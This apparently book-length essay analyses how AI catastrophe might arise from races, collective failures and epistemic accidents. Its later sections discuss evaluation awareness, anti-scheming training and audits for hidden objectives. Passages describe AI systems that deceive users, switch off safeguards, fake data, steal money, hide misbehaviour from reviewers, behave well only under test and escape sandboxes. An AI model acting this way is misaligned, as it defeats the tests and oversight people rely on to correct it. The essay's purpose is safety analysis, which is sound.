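In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed of AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the fastest possible AI development. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is high enough, they slow down to the pace of safety research without any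 law or treaty. If it is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

Firms may still race when the risk of disaster is alarming. Suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 6 per cent a year and keeping pace with safety research raises them by 3 per cent. In this model, slowing down benefits the firms only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 3 per cent a year. If the risk were a constant 2 per cent a year, they would race, and the chance that a disaster had happened would pass one half within 35 years. Shareholders might approve of racing at that risk, but a careful person who counted everyone else's losses could not. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses into account.

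They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival responds, so breaking an understanding becomes more tempting. Both findings can be right. When each team chooses only once, learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms can keep adjusting, each can see the other speed up and do the same, and the prospect of that response makes it safer to hold back. AI companies release new systems every few months, so their situation seems closer to the second, at least until one release settles the race.

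Models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model a disaster hits all firms equally. In an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. That assumption fits ordinary product failures better than a system that escapes human control, which would affect everyone.

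### The unilateralist's curse

Careful people can cause a disaster without competing, simply because there are several of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants the common good, estimates the action's value with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, one member who mistakenly judges it to be good is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

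Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person will wrongly think the action beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. Five people who judge independently will all decline with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. With twenty people it is 97 per cent.

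One of the paper's examples is the spread of rabbits in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have released rabbits there, but the landowner Thomas Austin did it in 1859, reportedly because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In AI, the group might be five developers who have each built a similar system and must decide whether it is safe to release. Their errors would be correlated, since they use many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. That makes it less likely that one developer is much more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that all five are wrong together.

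Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They could share their evidence or take a vote. In the example with five people, a majority would wrongly favour the action only 3 per cent of the time. Even people who cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. Under the paper's assumptions about how good such actions usually are, each of two people should act only if she estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if she estimates it at more than 1.

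Whether the person who goes ahead is at fault depends on what she knows about the others. If she doesn't know that anyone else has considered the question, her decision may be unlucky but defensible. If she knows that four competent colleagues have looked at it and declined, she has evidence that her estimate is too high, and she is wrong to ignore it. Heads of AI companies follow their rivals closely, so they would usually know that others were holding back, though they might not know why.

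The strongest evidence against the proposal is that many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. The paper itself mentions Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this record as a reason to welcome independent action. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A simpler reply for AI catastrophes is that a society can recover and learn from a bad leak, but not from extinction.

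The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and five governments judge it with the same random errors, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will refuse to sign.

### What people do in experiments and games

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups respond to a shared danger. They put players in groups of ten and gave them money to buy chips for a common pool. If a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge a contribution before they decided, but the pledges were not binding.

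When the players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, contributions collapsed and the groups suffered the loss. Players' pledges were lower than their proposals, and their contributions were lower still.

The difference arises because one more chip can save its owner far more when the threshold is known. With a known threshold of 150 and 149 chips in the pool, the last chip might cost its owner a euro but would save her €15. With an unknown threshold, a chip in the uncertain range lowers the chance of the loss by only one in 100, which is worth 15 cents to her and €1.50 to the whole group. Someone who counted the others' losses would therefore contribute if she expected enough of them to do so too, but if she expected the total to stay below 100, she would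 expect her chips to make no difference. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range, and groups often cooperated again once the uncertainty was small enough.

This result is worrying for AI because nobody knows how capable a system can become before its developers lose control of it. Leaders could all agree that there is a limit they must not exceed and still exceed it. However, the players had only small sums at stake, and heads of government have advisers, inspectors and years to talk.

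Role-playing games come closer to the decisions that AI leaders would face. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, the teams choose a few policies and divide their researchers among projects, and they may keep either decision secret. When a team deploys a radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, with the odds depending on the safety work that players have done.

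In the games, companies almost always ended up racing when research was public. They spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but someone usually broke the agreement. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay in almost all the games, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

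In at least 10 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and many others were training to. This suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people wait. But a team that publicly promises safety research and secretly skips it is not behaving defensibly, so much of what happened resembles misconduct under pressure more than blameless catastrophe. The game also gave companies goals to win, and a bad dice roll had no real casualties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who designed the game also ran it and wrote the study, and facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

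*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a newer study, puts language models in charge of two companies that choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 unit and unsafe development by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to the company's risk of losing everything it has earned. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The leading language models followed more extreme policies than people did. Because each company's risk falls only on itself, the game measures how much danger players will accept for themselves and provides little evidence about whether they would impose it on everyone else.

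### The production web

Models and games leave out most of what happens in an economy, so some researchers have written scenarios instead. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how companies could automate humanity out of existence without anyone deciding to. Critch and Russell later used a shorter version of this story to illustrate diffusion of responsibility.

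The story begins when technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another because those deals close faster. Eventually they can supply all of each other's needs. One of them produces software that improves the management software, and within a few years nearly all the human staff have left with generous redundancy payments.

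These companies produce cheap goods in enormous quantities, so it is hard to argue in court that they are harming anyone. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need to track what is happening. The companies' real objectives lie in vast networks of parameters that nobody understands. Even the boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

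Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand better reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or decline. The ending is the same because the pressure to produce more cheaply is still there. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

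A reader who admired the post thought it assumed businesses were far more efficient than they are. Large companies can survive for years without making the most profitable change, and customers may object to such a change. That is a good reason to expect the process to take longer and to stall in some industries, but it doesn't show that the process would stop altogether. Another reader thought the story distracted from the larger danger of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The production web also depends partly on that danger, because its companies run on objectives that nobody intended. If the software reliably did what its owners wanted, they could tell it to spare the farmland.

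The early decisions in this story are easy to defend. A manager who buys useful software has no reason to think she is endangering humanity. The later decisions are harder to defend, because the boards and regulators can see that they no longer understand the companies, yet let them keep growing. Each could truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but governments can act together. A careful government would at least try to do so before the factories became impossible to close.

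### Catastrophe through chaos

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a faster and less orderly scenario. He considers it the most typical way AI could go badly wrong, though he also thinks AI development could go well.

In his account, AI systems can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. Developers can control these systems well enough to make a lot of money from them, but they have no reliable way to control anything much smarter. The systems sometimes try to deceive their users or switch off their safeguards. People get used to this because nothing disastrous happens and the benefits are large. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and each copies the others' improvements within a few months. Governments have passed no strong laws, and the armed forces worry more about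 a rival country getting ahead than about the technology escaping control.

The step from these systems to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. In that time, several dangers grow at once. A country that is falling behind might start a war, someone might use AI to make a new disease, a company or government might seize power, or an AI system might take control. Hobbhahn doesn't know which would happen first. He writes that every actor's behaviour is "plausible, given their incentives, uncertainty, and time pressure", and he expects them all to blame one another afterwards.

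Plausible conduct can still be indefensible. Hobbhahn says that people in his scenario continue partly because of motivated reasoning, believing what it suits them to believe. An executive who convinces herself that she must win because her rivals are worse has made an error if a careful person would have looked harder at the evidence. The same is true of governments that have no plan for superintelligence after years of warnings. Some of the later decisions might be defensible, because by then people would have only weeks to choose among bad options, but the earlier failure to prepare would be much less defensible.

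A reader objected that a smaller disaster would probably come first and frighten people into acting. He thought dozens of deaths in a single incident might be enough, and pointed out that different countries had drawn very different conclusions from nuclear accidents. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI has become so valuable by then that even severe accidents seem acceptable. It is hard to know which of them is right, because public reactions depend heavily on how an accident happens and whom it kills. Another reader thought clever interventions might still improve coordination, and events have partly supported that hope. Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any leading company would voluntarily pause, but in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced their support, which is much easier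 than carrying out a slowdown.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. It reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

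AI would weaken that dependence in stages. Companies would replace workers because AI is cheaper, and a growing share of income would go to whoever owns the machines. Governments would come to rely on taxes from those machines and on AI officials and security forces, so they would have less to fear from voters or strikers. AI systems would write more of what people read and become companions to more people, and ideas suited to this new environment would spread. Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, wealthy automated companies could buy political influence, and governments that depend on them would have little reason to restrain them. Eventually, people might be unable to change course even if most of them wanted to.

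States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some of their governments can pay for an army and a police force without taxing citizens much, so citizens have less power to demand a say. But oil states still need people to run them, and several, such as Norway, were stable democracies before they found oil and have remained so. This suggests that established institutions can last a long time under these conditions.

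The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would have AI systems working for them too. If those systems were loyal and intelligent, they would warn their users that they were losing influence and help them organise. Shareholders in the automated companies would also keep their shares. But the argument doesn't depend on the AI systems being disloyal. A worker may understand why she is losing her bargaining power and still be unable to stop it, and a shareholder's claim is only as secure as the courts that enforce it. The objection makes the scenario less likely, but even well-advised people would still have to act together to prevent it.

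This scenario would also give leaders the longest warning, because the harm builds up slowly. Any one company's decision to automate might be defensible, but it is hard to see how governments could watch their citizens lose power for decades, do nothing, and claim to have been careful.

### Leaders who see the race coming

Besides racing or stopping alone, a leader who can see that a race is dangerous could negotiate. If a careful person would have tried to negotiate, failing to try is an error, even if every later decision was the best available. Whether a careful person would have tried depends on what she could reasonably expect to achieve.

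Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent after looking at surveys of researchers. If the states fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, both race, most likely when they are nearly level. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause for purely selfish reasons. Under some conditions, the leading state prefers to pause but the one behind still races.

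In another range, each state would pause if it could trust the other to do the same, but would otherwise race. Negotiation could then determine whether they pause or race, so a leader who believed she was in this position and never approached the other side would be making an error. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025. Its conclusion depends on how badly leaders believe a catastrophe would hurt them, and according to the study, the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

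*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, that the players in its model race however large the catastrophe would be. Each player would suffer the same harm whether it moved first or was overtaken, so only the prize affects its choice. This reasoning holds if the rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but not if both sides can hold back, because then the catastrophe might not happen. Leaders cannot know which situation they are in without finding out whether the other side is willing to talk.

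Finding out whether a rival would cooperate usually costs little compared with what is at stake. Suppose that negotiations would cost $1 billion and had a 1 percent chance of success, but success would lower the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by five percentage points. Negotiating would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, which is more than it would cost, so Hand's formula would require the attempt. A leader could still defend refusing to negotiate if she had evidence that a rival would use the talks to catch up in secret. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A careful person would ask why falling behind seemed unacceptable and whether anyone had tested that belief.

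Whether a leader's conduct is defensible also depends on her authority. The head of one company cannot bind foreign competitors, and competition law may limit what she can agree with domestic ones. She can ask her government to act and tell it truthfully what her systems can do. Presidents and prime ministers can approach each other directly, so their failure to try is harder to defend. By the autumn of 2026 they could hardly claim they had no warning, because more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter urging the American government to support international work on the tools for slowing AI development.

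Competitors who try to cooperate can still fail. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the players could all make promises, but cooperation failed because nobody knew where the threshold was. Two governments might negotiate in good faith, find no way to check each other's laboratories, and resume racing because each had sound reasons to doubt the other. If the race then ended in disaster, an inquiry might find that nobody on either side had made an error.

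## How catastrophe can follow from what nobody could have known

A developer with no competitors and plenty of time could still cause a catastrophe, because careful people can act on the best knowledge available and be wrong. The sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer studied how this happens with older technologies. Perrow argued that small faults sometimes combine in ways nobody could have predicted, and Downer argued that good engineering sometimes rests on a well-tested belief that turns out to be false.

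### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to intervene. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) illustrates the difference. An assembly line is tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts everything, but its steps follow a visible sequence. A university has many interacting parts, but trouble in the sociology department won't quickly spread to the physics department. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so a fault can spread before anyone understands it.

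Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, trouble with a blocked water filter cut off water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needed cooling.

Emergency pumps started, but the valves on both of their supply lines were closed. The plant's licence forbade it to run with both valves closed, according to an article in Physics Today. An operator noticed after 14 seconds that the pumps were running, but he missed two lights showing that the valves were shut. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators found and opened the valves.

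Meanwhile, rising pressure had opened a relief valve, as its designers intended. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. On the control panel, the valve appeared to be closed, because the panel's light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

The operators also had no way to see how much water covered the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no water gauge because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Staff relied on the gauge of a connected tank, the pressurizer, and assumed that if the tank held enough water, the reactor did too. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that there was too much water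 and cut back the emergency supply. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the fuel melted. The backgrounder ranks the accident as the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although it killed and injured nobody.

Perrow's theory fits the operators well, since most of what they did made sense given what their instruments showed, but it fits the managers less well. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the accident that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and inspectors found many instruments out of calibration. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that this could uncover the fuel, but nobody passed the warning on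 to Three Mile Island. Careful managers at the utility and the manufacturer would probably have prevented the meltdown.

Someone was therefore probably to blame for the best-known normal accident. Perrow never claimed that such accidents were common. He used "normal" to mean inevitable, and he did not count Challenger, the Bhopal chemical leak or Chernobyl as normal accidents. He later excluded the financial crisis of 2008 as well.

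His reasoning about combinations of faults doesn't depend on Three Mile Island. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million combinations of three parts. If each combination had one chance in ten billion of causing an accident in a given year, the plant would have an accident about every 60 years. However careful its engineers were, they could have examined only a tiny fraction of those combinations in advance.

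### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when 18 feet of its roof tore off. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed with everyone else alive.

Boeing's engineers had believed this could not happen. They had divided the aircraft's metal skin into panels about ten inches square, with strips called tear straps between them. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn aside, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. To test it, the engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as they expected in an aircraft's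 lifetime, and found no major cracks.

The test fuselage was new and stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had made 89,680 flights, and had spent its service life in warm, salty air. Its metal sheets had not bonded properly at the factory, so salt water crept between them and corroded the joints. The rivets then carried loads the glue should have carried, and tiny cracks formed at one rivet hole after another. Engineers knew about cracks of this kind but thought that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. They had not realised that a row of small cracks could suddenly join.

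Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical belief proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He argues that more rigorous testing cannot rule such accidents out. No test reproduces the whole world, so engineers have to choose which conditions matter, partly by using the theory they are testing. Boeing's engineers thought that repeated pressurisation caused metal fatigue, so they reproduced the pressurisation and left out the age, the salt water and the bad glue.

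Epistemic accidents are also more likely than Perrow's to recur. The coincidences at Three Mile Island might never happen again, but a false belief about metal fatigue endangers every aircraft of the same design until someone corrects it. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, and investigators could not work out why. Another broke up from the same cause in April, before they had recovered enough wreckage to discover that the fuselage was cracking from fatigue.

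New technology is especially vulnerable because nobody has had time to discover which beliefs about it are false. Civil aviation became very safe partly by changing slowly and learning from its crashes. The head of the US Federal Aviation Administration told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a fifty-to-seventy-year process. Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents*, extends the argument to nuclear reactors and other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic.

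However, Aloha 243 is a poor example of an accident without errors. Federal investigators at the NTSB voted 4–1 to put the main blame on the airline's maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. Their summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, also criticises the airline's management, the FAA and Boeing.

Corrosion in these joints had been public knowledge since 1970. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting all of them for cracks, but the FAA required airlines to inspect only two. The FAA's later account, *Boeing 737-200*, describes how Aloha split its major inspection into 52 packages of work, some of which mechanics did overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next day. Analysis after the accident found cracks that the required inspections should have caught. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she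 boarded but didn't tell the crew.

Careful maintenance would probably have saved the flight, but the false belief still helped to cause the accident. Engineers had left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft because they expected any serious crack to open a visible flap and release the air safely. Downer accepts that readers may explain the accident differently, but says his argument doesn't depend on his explanation. It requires only that some well-supported beliefs are false and that people sometimes build on them. Both premises are hard to deny, but they don't establish how often such accidents happen.

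### High reliability and nuclear weapons

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had run for years with remarkably few serious accidents. They found that staff looked for small failures and reported them quickly, trained constantly, and checked one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knew most took charge, regardless of rank. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) quotes the high reliability school's view that "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies".

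Their evidence shows that good organisation matters a great deal, even in systems that Perrow would call complex and tightly coupled. But these organisations have long experience that AI developers lack. A carrier crew, for example, lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from every bad landing. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, and a company that has just built a new kind of AI system has no such record.

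Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the United States had handled its nuclear weapons. This was a favorable case for high reliability theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but Sagan found many more close calls than the official record suggested.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at nearby airfields. At one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway once he learned there was no attack.

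In another case, a safety measure could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or the equipment had broken down. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like an attack.

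In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why nuclear organisations cannot be as safe as they hope. Extra safety devices add complexity to an already complex system and often fail together from the same hidden cause. The parts are tightly coupled, so when one fails, others quickly follow. People also have their own interests, so they learn less from accidents than they should. This last reason weakens the case that nobody was to blame, because an officer who hides an embarrassing report has at least made an error.

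Defenders of the high reliability school can answer that no accidental nuclear war has happened. But UNIDIR warns against concluding that a nuclear detonation in a populated area is unlikely in future because none has happened since 1945. Even if the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 44 per cent. The record is evidence against very high estimates of the danger, but it isn't enough to tell whether the risk is small or tiny. Sagan's close calls are useful because they show how near some failures came, but they also show that somebody stopped each one.

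### Why extra layers can add so little

Engineers usually guard against ignorance by layering checks, so that if one misses a fault, another will catch it. If each check misses one dangerous fault in ten and the checks fail independently, two together miss one in 100 and three miss one in 1,000.

Now imagine that 5 per cent of dangerous faults are of a kind that no check can detect. Each check still misses one fault in ten overall, so anyone who examined a single check would notice no difference. In combination, though, the checks perform much worse:

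| Number of checks | Faults missed if failures are independent | Faults missed if 5% escape every check |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Six | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Adding more checks of the same kind after the second achieves almost nothing. A different kind of check would help much more, even if it were worse at finding ordinary faults. For example, a check that caught half of the faults that all the others miss would reduce the share of faults missed to about 2.5 per cent.

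The closed valves at Three Mile Island show the same problem. Two emergency lines should have been much safer than one, but staff had probably closed both for the same routine test two days earlier and forgotten to reopen them. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that regulators' predictions about the benefits of duplicate parts are less reliable than they look, because the parts may share weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

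### When a model passes every test

A misaligned AI model could pass every test its developer knows. If training produced an aim that matches the intended one in all the situations the testers tried, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. This would be an epistemic accident much like Aloha 243. Unlike an aircraft, however, a model might be able to tell a test from real use and behave well only because it is being tested. Every test it recognised would then miss the misalignment for the same reason.

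In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The experiment showed that models could recognise tests when asked, but not that they would think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

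In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to secretly break rules or hide information. In one of them, o3, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and nobody can easily tell how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

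Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is misaligned, and has a set of tests that would catch 99 per cent of misaligned models. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if half of all misaligned models would recognise the tests and behave well during them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent. Running the tests again, or asking an outside team to run them, would barely change that figure.

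Methods that don't depend on the model's behaviour could help, because they may fail for different reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there might be something to find, and an aim installed on purpose may be easier to discover than one that arises by accident.

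The evidence mainly weakens the claim that a model is safe because it passed a test. It does not show that the models of 2025 were hiding dangerous aims. A model may recognise a test because the scenario is unrealistic, as many of the scenarios were.

### When ignorance stops being an excuse

Boeing's engineers didn't know how a row of small cracks could join, and had little reason to doubt the tests that should have revealed it. AI developers don't know whether their models have hidden aims, but they do have reason to doubt their tests. OpenAI's researchers helped measure the problem, and Anthropic had publicly admitted that its quick biology tests were inconclusive.

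Even when nobody could have identified the fault that caused a catastrophe, people could still have suspected that there was one, because a careful person can estimate the chance of a failure without knowing what form it will take. If a chief executive's own staff told her why the tests were unreliable and she still treated a 5 per cent risk as 0.1 per cent, she would be making an error.

This makes the careful company in the opening example, whose system passed every test, look less secure. The outside teams that repeated its tests protected it against sloppy work but not against a weakness in the tests. A careful executive would have asked whether any of the checks could fail for different reasons from the rest. The company's slow release to customers who could manage without the product was a better precaution, because it limited the damage from faults that appeared early. But it would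 have done little against a system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave.

Her decision could still be defensible if she had asked these questions, used the best independent checks available, kept the system away from anything whose loss would be catastrophic, and had good reason to think that waiting would be worse. Connecting the system to several countries' electricity grids would be much harder to defend. Tight coupling is partly a choice. Instead of letting AI systems act without human approval, companies can slow them down and keep a way to switch back, though this is more expensive and less convenient.

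Downer points out that if people refused to fly until engineers had settled every disagreement, they would never fly. That is a good argument for aviation, where a crash kills a few hundred people at most and engineers can learn from it. It is much weaker for a technology whose first serious failure could be too destructive to recover from. Copies of one AI model also share its faults and may run in thousands of places at once, so developers might not get an early, limited accident to learn from, as aircraft engineers did with the Comet.

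Perrow drew a stricter conclusion than Downer. He thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because accidents were inevitable and could do more harm than the technologies were worth. Many people reject his verdict on nuclear power, but they can still accept his reasoning about responsibility. The people who decided to build a system may have been able to avoid an accident that no operator could have prevented. If leaders build an AI system that careful leaders would not have built until there was a better way to test it, a resulting catastrophe would be due to their error, even if nobody made a mistake afterwards.

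## How leaders' mistakes could cause catastrophe

Leaders make a serious error if they build a system before anyone can test it properly. They can make others later by dismissing a warning, misjudging what the system can do, neglecting security, skipping a precaution they know about, or responding too late. One such error usually wouldn't cause a catastrophe alone, because other people and safeguards can still prevent the harm.

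All five appear in a story in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on the blog Cold Takes. The story is his default picture of what would happen if people paid little attention to the danger, though he doesn't expect the details to come true.

In the story, AI systems that answer customers' questions sometimes give false or offensive replies. Companies train them to behave better, and the problems become rarer. Later, more capable systems fake research data and steal money while trying to do their jobs. Companies respond in the same way and again count fewer incidents. But this training penalises only the misbehaviour that people discover, so the systems learn to misbehave when nobody will notice.

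In one scenario, two people at an AI company argue about whether to build a model ten times as large. The enthusiast points to a chart showing that incidents have fallen almost to zero. The critic answers that the systems may be getting better at hiding their misbehavior, and that specialists studied one that stole money for a week and couldn't work out why it did so. The critic suggests waiting, asking the government to regulate everyone, protecting the models from foreign spies, and spending more on safety research. The enthusiast rejects each idea because competitors would get ahead. AI systems go on to manage companies' finances and fleets of military drones. By the time many people are calling for a halt, the systems have too much power for anyone to stop them.

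The refusal to stop alone is easier to defend than the others, because a company might have good reason to think that a rival would overtake it. But that is an argument for asking the government to restrain everyone, which the enthusiast also refuses to do. And moving a few more people to safety research would hardly have lost the company the race.

### From the decision to the harm

When a leader dismisses a warning, a known fault stays in the system. The company releases the system, customers come to depend on it, and the fault reappears on a much larger scale. In the opening example, the executive ignored a report that the system hid faults from reviewers. That mistake became irreversible only because the board and the regulator also missed the report, and the electricity companies connected the system without keeping a way to run their grids by hand. A second person with the power to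 stop the release could have prevented the disaster.

A developer that misjudges a system's abilities will choose the wrong safeguards. Suppose it believes its model cannot find new weaknesses in software, perhaps because testers gave the model too little time. It then runs the model on computers that only a skilled hacker could break out of, and the model turns out to have that skill. People can still undo the harm as long as they can find and switch off every copy of the model. They may lose that chance if, before anyone notices the misjudgement, the model spreads to computers nobody is watching or takes control of something people cannot do without.

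The harm from poor security can become irreversible sooner, because a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's files. The thief could remove the safeguards or keep training the model with less care. Karnofsky imagines an authoritarian government using a stolen model to defeat its enemies and keep its ruler in power indefinitely. To do this, the government would also need enough computing power to run the model on a large scale, and other countries would have to lack comparable defences.

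Skipping a precaution matters only when the remaining ones fail. Usually they hold, so leaders who skipped one may conclude that it was unnecessary and skip another. The harm becomes irreversible if the remaining precautions share a weakness, or if leaders keep removing precautions until none is left.

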